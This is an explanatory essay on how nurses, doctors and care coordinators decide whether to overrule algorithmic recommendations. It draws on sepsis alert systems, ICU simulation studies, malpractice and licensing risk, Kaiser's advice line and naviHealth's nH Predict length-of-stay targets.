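Nurses in Malawi wanted this kind of backing but did not have it. For *Challenges and recommendations to improve implementation of phototherapy among neonates* (2022), Kinshella, Salimu and colleagues interviewed 19 health workers and 12 relatives of newborns at two public hospitals. Phototherapy treats jaundice by shining light on the baby's skin, which helps the body remove bilirubin, a yellow substance that can damage the brain if it builds up. Neither hospital had the handheld device that estimates bilirubin through the skin, so staff pressed a baby's forehead or chest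 and judged the colour by eye.

Nurses and clinicians sometimes disagreed about what they saw. The nurses thought they were better at spotting small changes because they saw the same baby every day, while a different doctor might come each time. But the clinicians had more say over treatment. One nurse described a situation in which she thinks a baby is jaundiced and the doctor decides the baby is fine. "The doctor has more power than the nurse," she said. She wanted staff to measure bilirubin and let the result determine the treatment.

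She was describing what she hoped a measurement would do. Kinshella and colleagues did not study wards before and after they got the device. Having a test available may not be enough, either. The district hospital's laboratory could reportedly return a bilirubin result within about an hour, but the hospital had no procedure for checking babies' levels.

### When the score is low

A measurement would sometimes have shown that the Malawian doctor was right. That is good for the baby if the measurement is accurate, but a nurse who relies on a number to win an argument can also lose one because of it.

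If the British patient took 20 breaths a minute instead of 21, he would get no points for breathing and his total would drop from five to three. His condition would be almost the same, but his score would no longer be high enough to trigger an urgent review. A busy doctor could reasonably ask why the nurse was phoning about a score of three. Under the score's official guidance, staff should seek help if they are worried, whatever the total, but a nurse who does so must again rely on her own standing. She may even be worse off than if the hospital had no score, because the doctor can cite the low total against her.

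How much a low score should reassure the doctor depends on why the nurse is worried. If she is worried about the patient's pulse and temperature, the score already takes them into account and is a good reason to be calmer. If she has noticed that his skin is mottled or that he has stopped chatting to his neighbour, the score may not include it. A doctor on the phone can't easily tell which it is, so the nurse has to explain what she saw that the score leaves out. This account is an inference from how the scores work, and it is unclear how often doctors use low scores to turn nurses away.

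One remedy is to make the nurse's judgment part of the score. CONCERN, an American early warning system, is modelled on how nurses watch their patients, according to the consultancy ZRG. Nurses tend to check on a patient more often, and record more, when they are worried. A model that detects this pattern can turn a nurse's unease into a warning that the doctor also sees. ZRG reports that a large randomised trial, published in 2025, found a statistically significant reduction linked to the system among hospital inpatients. Rossetti (2026), a named inventor on a patent application for CONCERN, partly attributes the trial's outcomes to earlier escalation of care. One weakness of the approach is that a nurse with too many patients may be very worried about one of them but have no time to chart it.

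At Our Lady of the Lake Health, a hospital in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, the chief nursing officer worked with physicians to reduce tedious sepsis alerts in the emergency department by adding two questions for nurses to the electronic record (Hatfield, 2025). The nurse has to decide whether the patient has an altered mental state or a suspected infection, according to AONL's *Nurse-led sepsis protocol saves time, lives*. The hospital reports 39 percent fewer sepsis deaths, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from asking the nurses.

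### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave its nurses a far more sophisticated score, but the nurses found that doctors did not automatically respect it. The score came from Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis and went live in the emergency department in November 2018. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied how the hospital fitted the system into daily work. Elish, an anthropologist, spent days shadowing and interviewing the nurses and emergency doctors.

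The hospital already had pop-up sepsis alerts, but staff got so many that they had learned to dismiss them. So the developers sent the new alerts to the rapid response nurses, who normally help when patients get worse. The nurses watched the system on iPads and were supposed to phone an emergency doctor immediately about anyone it flagged as high risk.

WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* recounts that some doctors reacted with indifference or suspicion when nurses brought them Sepsis Watch alerts. Many were not used to taking direction from nurses. Others wanted to know why the system had flagged the patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses. A nurse using an early warning score can list the vital signs that raised it, but Sepsis Watch had no function for explaining its alerts, so the nurses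 had to ask doctors to act on a number that neither could explain.

The nurses responded by reading the patient's chart before they called, so they could defend the warning with clinical facts. "We would gather more information to arm ourselves for that phone call," Sarro said. They also learned to avoid calling at certain times of day and to judge whether a doctor was in the mood to hear about an algorithm. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they asked how the doctors were doing and used what they knew of the team's schedules.

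Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", the effort needed to mend working relationships that a new technology has disrupted. They count managing the professional hierarchy as repair work, and also the emotional labor of choosing how to tell a doctor about a risk score. They argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue it. The algorithm gave the nurses a reason to call, but they still needed tact and clinical knowledge for the call to succeed.

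The lack of explanations caused problems for both nurses and doctors. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords. One doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. A nurse would have easily persuaded that doctor to act on an alert, whether or not the alert was correct. After feedback from Sarro and other nurses, the developers changed the system's training and documentation.

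Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved the care of patients with sepsis. Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' phone calls were partly responsible, since regular reminders would have kept sepsis on doctors' minds whatever the algorithm contributed. Duke has kept investing in the system, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) lists the expansion of a second version to another Duke hospital.

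### What a nurse's call adds to an alert

Reading the chart first may also have made the nurses' calls more informative. Suppose 20 of every 100 alerts are for patients who have sepsis. If a nurse has to pass on every alert, one call in five is about a septic patient, and the doctor learns nothing from the call beyond the alert itself. Now suppose she reads the charts and calls only when she agrees with the alert. If she agrees for 16 of the septic patients and 24 of the others, two in five of her 40 calls are about septic patients. Doctors then have more reason to listen to her, but she has not called about four patients who needed treatment.

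These numbers are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. A rule that makes nurses pass on every alert protects them from blame for calling, but makes their calls easier to ignore. Letting them decide which alerts to pass on makes each call mean more, but exposes them to blame if they don't call and the patient deteriorates.

*It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study done with the support of University Hospitals in Cleveland, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians follow the expected steps of care. If a nurse's response changes what the physician does, a hospital that measures only whether physicians follow the alerts will miss part of why they do.

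*Value of Algorithm-Enabled Process Innovation* (2023), an earlier paper that Ayvaci and Özer co-wrote, examined what happens when a hospital reorganises work and redefines roles around a simple rule-based sepsis alert. It estimated that the change would save 181 lives among the 3,739 sepsis patients in the study period, or about five in every hundred. The benefit depended on how busy staff were and how they responded to the algorithm's accuracy. The estimate covers the alert and the reorganisation together, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from nurses' influence over physicians.

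Designers can also choose who gets the alert. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes a tool whose designers deliberately sent its warnings to emergency nurses instead of physicians. A randomised trial called SEPTIC, registered in Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*, compares alerts to nurses only, to prescribing clinicians only, to both, and to neither. Its main outcome is how quickly patients get treatment. If alerts to nurses alone worked about as well as alerts to prescribers alone, that would suggest nurses can get prescribers to act on them. Some hospitals skip the conversation between staff and let the AI summon a rapid response team itself. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) links this arrangement to fewer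 inpatient deaths.

### A nurse who argues with the doctor

At Duke, the nurse supported the algorithm's advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether a nurse could change a doctor's mind about dangerous AI advice. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a bedside nurse played by a member of the research team.

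Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluids and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI and could revise the decision. The researchers had made up these doses, which were safe for four patients and severely too high or too low for the other two. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop a machine if it were about to carry out the AI's recommendation.

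The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Unsafe advice also raised requests for a second opinion from 40 to 57 percent. Junior doctors asked for one 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors. A strange recommendation may therefore give a junior doctor a reason to call a senior one, much as a high score gives a nurse a reason to call a doctor.

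For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's decision. She succeeded with 2 of the 38 doctors. Both were juniors who had planned to stop the unsafe recommendation but agreed to let it through.

Most of the doctors had already decided to stop the dangerous advice, so the nurse was usually arguing for the wrong answer and they were right not to listen. This result therefore doesn't prove that doctors ignore nurses. A few doctors had accepted the advice, perhaps six if they behaved as they did in the other unsafe case. With them, the nurse was arguing for the patient's safety, and she persuaded none of them. An overseer most needs to be heeded in that situation, but six doctors are too few to say much about it.

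Both persuaded doctors were juniors, but that is weak evidence too. About 17 of the 38 doctors in the study were juniors, so if two doctors had changed their minds at random, both would have been juniors about one time in five. With so few doctors, the true rate of persuasion could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 18 percent.

The nurse also had few facts about the patient to argue with. Her script covered the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position, whereas Adam Hart had found a dialysis catheter that directly affected whether his patient should get fluids. After a shift with a patient, a real nurse would often know something the doctor did not. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the points in the script might have protected the two doctors who gave in.

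The simulation also took away a decision that nurses often make. Intensive care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the bedside nurse adjust the drug within a reasonable range to reach it. Many of the AI systems in development for this work recommend exact doses instead. If a hospital adopted one and doctors prescribed what it recommended, a nurse who now adjusts the dose on her own judgment might have to phone a doctor and ask.

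## Who is blamed for following or overruling a recommendation

An intensive care nurse who gives a dose that an AI recommended may be held responsible if it harms the patient, even if a doctor approved it. She may also be held responsible for the harm if she refuses to give a dose the patient needed. The consequences she expects to face for each mistake can determine whether she objects, however much she knows about the patient.

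### Four outcomes

The table shows who might face consequences in American health care when a worker follows or overrules a recommendation, depending on whether the recommendation was right. It is only a rough guide, because the case law on AI is still developing.

| What happened | Worker | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right recommendation | Normally none | Normally none | Normally none |
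| Followed a wrong recommendation | Blame for relying on it too much | Liability for the worker's negligence, or for how it introduced the system | Possible liability if the product was defective |
| Overruled a right recommendation | Blame for ignoring a warning | Liability for the worker's negligence | Normally none |
| Overruled a wrong recommendation | Rarely a lawsuit, but possible discipline for departing from protocol | Normally none | Normally none |

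A nurse can be blamed for following an AI recommendation or for overruling it. *Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Nursing Practice* is guidance from CNA, an insurer, and NSO, which arranges CNA's malpractice cover for nurses. It warns that a claimant might accuse a nurse of departing from the standard of care (the care a reasonably careful nurse would have given) by overriding an alert, relying too heavily on AI or failing to act on a risk that AI identified.

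*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability for Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) notes that liability is likely to influence hospitals and developers as well as physicians. A bedside nurse has fewer ways to respond to liability than any of them. A hospital can decline to buy a system and a developer can redesign it, but the nurse has to deal with whatever alert appears.

### Courts, licensing boards and managers

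To win a malpractice case, a patient or their family generally has to show that careless treatment caused an injury. A nurse who correctly overrules an alert therefore faces little legal risk, because nobody has been hurt. CNA and NSO's *Nurse Professional Liability Claim Report* (2025) puts the average cost of a claim at $236,749, although an insurer or employer usually pays.

A licensing board can act against a nurse even if no patient was injured. Employers, colleagues, patients and relatives can complain about a nurse, and some complaints are anonymous. A nurse who loses her license can no longer earn her living as a nurse, though defending a license costs far less than a malpractice claim. CNA and NSO's *Protecting Your License* covers 1,125 license cases that closed with a payment during a five-year period, and CNA and NSO paid an average of $6,304 per case to defend nurses' licenses.

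In older figures from NSO, boards closed about 46 percent of cases without action. About a quarter of the allegations concerned scope of practice. A nurse who replaces a recommended treatment with one of her own is more exposed to that allegation than a nurse who follows the protocol. None of these figures is specific to AI.

Managers can penalize a nurse sooner and with less evidence. Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative at a Kaiser Permanente call center in California, told The Markup that she had seen nurses get lower performance scores for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendations (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, 2026). She said the same happened to nurses who made an appointment for a patient without consulting a doctor.

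Other Kaiser nurses described pressure to finish calls within 15 minutes. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a union steward, had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found that the nurses had done everything right except stay under the limit. She had not seen anyone fired for exceeding it. A time limit can discourage overrides, because questioning a patient further or finding a doctor takes longer than accepting the recommendation on the screen.

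Kaiser said that it does not use average call length to assess performance and that people review the output of any tools it uses in its call centers. It declined to answer questions about its AI systems. The nurses spoke as their union prepared to negotiate a contract in which AI was likely to be an issue, so both sides had reasons to describe the workplace in a way that favored them. California legislators were considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation for overriding automated recommendations.

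The threat of discipline probably affects junior staff most. A nurse in her first year may never face a lawsuit, but her manager writes her reviews and may decide whether she keeps her job. She also has no long record to offset one bad score. This is an inference, because none of these sources measures which threat nurses fear most.

### How sure a worker has to be

A simple formula shows how these consequences affect the decision to overrule. Let *p* be the worker's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the harm to her from following a wrong recommendation, and *O* the harm to her from overruling a right one. Let *c* be the burden on her of overruling at all, right or wrong, which might be the trouble of phoning a doctor and writing a justification.

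If she follows the recommendation, her expected cost is *pF*. If she overrules it, her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*O* + *c*. Overruling is therefore better for her personally when

*p* > (*O* + *c*) / (*F* + *O*).

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Situation | F | O | c | How sure she must be that the recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken overrides cost far more than mistaken compliance | 2 | 10 | 1 | 92% |
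| The same, but deviating costs nothing in itself | 2 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| Mistaken overrides cost no more than mistaken compliance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Mistaken compliance costs as much as a mistaken override | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| Both mistakes cost the same and deviating costs nothing | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50% |

A nurse who is 80 percent sure that an alert is wrong would follow it in the first situation and overrule it in the last, even though she knows just as much in both and may have the same formal authority.

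If *c* is larger than *F*, the threshold rises above 100 percent, and she would follow the recommendation even if she were certain it was wrong. Melissa Beebe may have been close to this position with her leukemia patient, since drawing the blood was much less trouble than refusing.

The insurer's guidance also adds a little to *c*. CNA and NSO advise nurses to document their reasons for deviating from a recommendation, but don't specifically ask for reasons for following one. This is sensible advice for a nurse who may have to defend herself later, but it makes agreeing with the software less work than overruling it.

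A high threshold for overruling an alert can be good for patients. If missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary blood test, staff should do the test unless they are more than 95 percent sure the alert is wrong. The case for overruling was stronger with Adam Hart's dialysis patient, because the treatment might have harmed the patient. But if a hospital punishes every departure from protocol equally, nurses have the same personal threshold for overruling in both cases.

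*F* and *O* also depend on the chance that someone discovers the mistake. A mistaken override stands out in the record if the patient gets worse, but following a bad recommendation may look like routine care. This lowers the expected penalty for following it, even if the official penalty is severe.

Employers could make overruling more attractive by punishing people more for following wrong recommendations (raising *F*). But this would also punish workers who could not realistically have noticed the error. It may not make workers notice more errors either. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

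### Recommendations as costly defaults

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a similar pressure by treating a recommendation as a default that people are reluctant to depart from. In its main example, a judge can jail a defendant before trial, the safe choice, or release him, the risky one. The judge may have information the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

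Suppose that releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear counts as a loss of 3, and needlessly jailing someone counts as a loss of 1. A judge who cared only about these losses would release anyone whose risk of a bad outcome was 25 percent or less. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal loss for a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to jail and turns out to be wrong. If that loss is 6, the judge will overrule a recommendation to jail only when the risk is 10 percent or less. If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent after taking such a recommendation into account, the judge will now jail the defendant instead of releasing them.

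In the earlier formula, *F* is 1 and the personal loss raises *O* from 3 to 9. The judge must therefore be 90 percent sure, rather than 75 percent, that the recommendation to jail is wrong before overruling it. The model has no equivalent of *c*, because a judge who overrules the algorithm and turns out to be right loses nothing.

The same mechanism can make a judge too lenient. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge expects an extra loss for needlessly jailing someone against its advice, the judge will release some people they would otherwise have jailed. In both cases, the judge makes less use of what only the judge knows, which is one of the main reasons to have a person make the decision.

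McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the algorithm to recommend an option less often if people find it especially burdensome to overrule. They also suggest withholding a recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, so that the worker can decide without the added burden of deviating from it. Withholding it gives up some information, but in borderline cases that information may be less useful than the worker's freer judgment.

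The extra loss could come from workers' own psychology rather than from a manager or an audit. People often feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and may measure losses from the recommended action. If so, removing the official penalties would help but might not make workers as willing to choose a different action as they would be without a recommendation. The model shows how such a loss would change decisions, but doesn't measure its size for judges, doctors or anyone else.

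### What mock jurors decide

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how *F* and *O* compare in court. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested legal scholars' concern that doctors would face more liability if they followed AI advice to depart from standard care. In the experiment, 2,000 American adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the patient came to harm in every version.

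Participants were more lenient towards physicians who accepted AI advice to give standard care than towards those who rejected it. They showed no similar leniency towards physicians who rejected advice to give nonstandard care, even though those physicians had given standard care. Tobia and colleagues concluded that tort law was unlikely to undermine the use of medical AI tools and might even encourage it. However, physicians who rejected advice to give standard care had departed from both the AI and standard practice, so the first comparison does not isolate the effect of overruling the AI.

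Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 participants with a case in which a radiologist misses an abnormality on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist had no AI in some versions, while in others the AI either missed the abnormality too or found it.

When a radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56 percent of participants sided with the patient. The share was 73 percent when the AI had found the bleed and 50 percent when the AI had missed it too, so agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection, if any.

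Information about the AI's mistakes made a larger difference. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who knew the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of scans it clears that contain the abnormality. Perhaps the rate made participants realise that even a good system misses some bleeds, so they found the radiologist's mistake easier to excuse.

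These percentages suggest that jurors make overruling moderately riskier. If only the chance of losing in court mattered, *F* would be 50 and *O* would be 73, and a radiologist should overrule the AI when more than 59 percent sure it was wrong, well below the 92 percent in the first invented example. The calculation assumes that patients are equally likely to sue after either mistake and would win the same amount.

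That assumption fits a sepsis alert badly. A patient given an unnecessary blood test will probably never sue, but the family of someone who dies after a nurse dismisses a correct alert might. The gap between *F* and *O* could therefore be much wider for the nurse than for the radiologist, even if jurors judged the nurse and the radiologist identically.

A newer experiment by Bernstein, Michael Bruno and colleagues found that blame also depends on how a hospital organises the work. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a radiologist checking for a possible stroke missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury.

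Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how researchers varied the radiologist's use of AI. The radiologist read the scan either once, with the AI's result already available, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. Seventy-five percent of the mock jurors faulted the radiologist when the scan was read once, compared with 53 percent when it was read twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

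The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. Jurors may have seen the first, unaided reading as evidence of care. But reading twice takes time, and an employee usually can't adopt the practice without the employer's agreement. Part of a worker's legal risk therefore depends on managers' decisions about workflow and staffing.

The defendant was a physician in all three experiments, so they do not test how jurors would treat a nurse. Jurors might forgive a nurse who followed an alert on her hospital's instructions. They might also be harsher if she overruled it, since they may not think it was her place. Mock jurors also judge a short description of a case, without hearing competing experts or discussing the evidence with each other as real jurors do.

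Attitudes may change as AI becomes more accurate and more common. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest way to use AI for now was to confirm a clinician's own judgment. But she thought jurors might come to see following AI as the reasonable choice, even when it departs from traditional practice. Clinicians would then face more blame for overruling a correct recommendation, and could face less for following a wrong one.

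### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators thought the system had too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

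The operators had overruled an automated system that was right. But the control room had no direct display of the water level they needed, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Plant managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news coverage still focused on human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", although it also described systemic problems.

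Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the attention they received obscured the part played by designers, managers and regulators. This makes her idea of a "moral crumple zone" harder to apply than the metaphor suggests, because people can disagree about how much control a worker had and how much of the blame she deserved.

*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes how ordinary workplaces can create the same mismatch. Employees usually have no say in whether their employer adopts a decision system, but remain responsible for the decisions they make with it. Employers also expect them to work faster while checking suggestions they may only partly understand. Adensamer and colleagues argue that a person must be able to understand and question a system before anyone can hold them responsible for its use.

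Nurses' organisations sometimes accept this responsibility as part of the profession. ANA-NY (2026), a New York nurses' association, calls the nurse "the last line of defense" and compares questioning an AI's output to questioning a doctor's order. That could make nurses feel more entitled to object, but it could also make it easier to blame them for errors that a hospital or developer was better placed to prevent.

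### A call to Kaiser's advice line

A case at Kaiser only partly fits the idea. In March 2018, Christina Flach called Kaiser's helpline about her husband, Ken. According to Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Failure to refer patient to emergency room* (2022), she told an advice nurse that over six days he had been weak and wheezing, had felt burning in his chest, and had coughed up orange mucus. The nurse booked a telephone appointment with a physician, who spoke to Ken for about three minutes and diagnosed an upper respiratory infection. Ken went to an emergency room the next day with pneumonia and septic shock, and later died.

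The family argued that the nurse should have contacted the on-call doctor or sent Flach to an emergency room, and that the physician should have arranged an X-ray. An arbitrator awarded them almost $3 million in February 2022. According to a press release for the widow, *Kaiser Permanente Found Responsible for Death of Two-Time Wimbledon Champion Ken Flach* (24-7PressRelease, 2022), the arbitrator found that both the nurse and the doctor handled the calls below an acceptable standard. Kaiser's statement in KTVU's *California widow wins $3M after tennis star husband dies of sepsis* described its procedures for treating sepsis but did not directly address what happened before Flach reached the hospital.

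The arbitrator faulted a physician as well as the nurse, and Kaiser had to pay. The nurse seems to have had some control, if she could have called the on-call doctor or sent Flach to hospital. Neither the law reporter nor the press release mentions a software recommendation, so the award does not establish that a nurse was at fault for following an algorithm.

Her employer may still have influenced how she handled the call. An article in an early 2018 issue of National Nurses United's magazine describes Kaiser managers criticizing advice nurses who missed their time benchmarks, including one who received a formal warning. It also criticizes the workflow Kaiser designed between nurses and the telephone staff who answered calls first. The union was campaigning against these practices, and the accounts of the award do not show that they affected this call.

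If Vue's 2026 account is accurate, a Kaiser advice nurse may now lose points on her monthly score for overruling the software. The Flach award shows that an arbitrator can also fault a nurse for not sending a patient to hospital. The lower score could come within weeks, even if no patient was harmed, while the Flach family waited nearly four years for a ruling.

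## How managers limit overrides

Managers who want few overrides seldom have to ban them. They can make overrides slower by requiring a supervisor's approval or a written reason, and riskier by setting performance targets. According to Pa Vue, Kaiser's advice nurses could overrule the software but lost points for doing so. Staff who have too many cases, or who don't know how a score works, may never question the recommendation in the first place.

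### Who gains control

The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff studied paper mills, offices and other American workplaces as computers arrived. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she argued that computers both automate a job, by taking over tasks, and "informate" it, by producing a detailed record of how the work is going. Mill operators who had once judged pulp by its look and feel now had data on the whole process. The data could have given them a say in matters managers used to keep to themselves, but many managers saw this as a threat to their authority and used such data to watch workers instead. In Zuboff's account, the technology does not determine who gains control, and managers have reasons to keep it for themselves.

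Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, reviewing research on newer systems in *Algorithms at Work* (2020), put more weight on what employers gain. They argue that algorithms help employers direct workers by restricting their options or recommending one, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by replacing or rewarding them. Workers push back, and Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, summarizes their argument as describing a new contest over authority and decision rights.

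Their framework helps explain why workers who have the right to override a recommendation can still do so very rarely. A recommendation leaves the choice to the worker, but the employer may also record that choice and use it to rate her, so she has to consider her rating as well as the case.

### Needing someone else's approval

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score that uses county records to estimate the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The county investigates some of the highest-scoring reports by default, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor to override the default. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a study of these screeners, lists organizational pressures and incentives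 among the factors that affected how much they relied on the score.

While the Allegheny rule makes it harder to leave a high-scoring family alone, a rule at the American company naviHealth should, on paper, make it harder to refuse patients care. NaviHealth manages nursing home stays and other care after hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in 2020. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database to estimate how many days the patient will need in a nursing home.

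According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators may approve coverage, but only medical directors may deny it. The coordinators are mostly nurses and therapists, and the medical directors are physicians. If a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover the care, a medical director reviews the case. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each director.

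Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described a stricter arrangement in 2023, in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces. Internal documents showed that coordinators handling admission requests could not approve some groups of patients and had to refer those requests to a physician. These groups included most people who already lived in nursing homes, people with open wounds, and people whose dementia affected their therapy. One current and one former employee said the physicians usually refused. NaviHealth disputed that, but said it did not know its own denial rates. It said these cases were complex enough to need a doctor.

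On November 8, 2023, managers told the coordinators that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters". "You tied our hands so tight," one employee said of the old rules. The company attributed the change to an internal review and denied that it was related to growing federal scrutiny. Managers had taken away the coordinators' discretion by memo and could restore it the same way, with no change in the coordinators' licenses or training.

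Sending a case upward protects patients only if the person above reviews it properly. In 2021, naviHealth employees in at least two states complained that physicians were cutting off patients whom the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. According to STAT, a supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document.

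### The 1 percent target

NaviHealth also measured its coordinators against the software. In 2022 it set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the days that nH Predict had projected, according to documents that STAT obtained. For 2023 it narrowed the goal to less than 1 percent. The goal applied to the total for all of a coordinator's patients, so ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay 101 days in all. A presentation to staff showed a group of coordinators' monthly results.

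That is a very small margin. One coordinator had 27 patients, and the software projected a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had the same estimate, their projected stays would total 459 days, and the target would allow fewer than five extra days among them. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told Senate investigators about a patient with a projected stay of 13.2 days who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. One such patient would use more than three times the group's allowance, so the coordinator could meet the target only if other patients went home early.

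Coordinators could also miss the target by bad luck. Suppose the software is right on average, but patients' actual needs vary around its estimates with a standard deviation of eight days (an illustrative figure). A group of 27 patients would then need more days than the target allows about 46 percent of the time. Over a year, with perhaps 580 patients, the chance would still be around 30 percent. A coordinator whose patients needed more days could meet the target only by discharging some of them before they were ready.

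The tightening from 3 to 1 percent may be less drastic than it looks. According to the 2023 document, the figure includes short stays, such as when a patient returns quickly to the hospital, which would offset some of the long ones. The 2022 document doesn't mention short stays. A target for the total also leaves room for individual exceptions, but every additional day still counts against the coordinator, however well justified, so the target works like the burden *c* in the earlier formula.

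Former employees told STAT that managers questioned whether people who kept asking for exceptions needed retraining, and that employees could be fired for missing the length-of-stay target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet her goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case doesn't show that the company would have fired anyone over the target alone.

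UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said that physicians make the denials using Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several measures. If coordinators missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. The two sides may partly be describing the same thing, since a closer look could seem routine to the supervisor but feel like a warning to the coordinator.

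### The lawsuit

Patients' families sued in November 2023, and their case may eventually produce more evidence about these incentives. The court dismissed most of their claims but let them argue breach of contract, because UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs' requests were too broad. The magistrate judge denied them the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees but found the coordinators' records "directly relevant". If a company punishes staff for departing from an algorithm, that is at least some evidence about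 whether they made the decisions themselves or followed the algorithm.

The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The software's contribution to that increase is unclear because a new company took over the reviews at the same time. The increase is even weaker evidence of the effect of the 1 percent target, which came four years later.

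UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth rebranded NaviHealth as Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

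### Too little time, and too much to explain

The coordinator with 27 patients had been responsible for 40 in a recent week. Each case required collecting records, holding meetings and contacting the patient or a relative. "No one can be that fast," the coordinator told STAT. A heavy caseload, like the pressure on Kaiser's nurses to keep calls short, encourages staff to accept the software's output.

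Full authority to overrule a system may not help doctors who have no time to use it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a separate suit alleging that the insurer Cigna's system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. Cigna is fighting the case. If the allegation is right, the doctors could have rejected any of the system's suggestions but had only about a second for each claim to find a reason.

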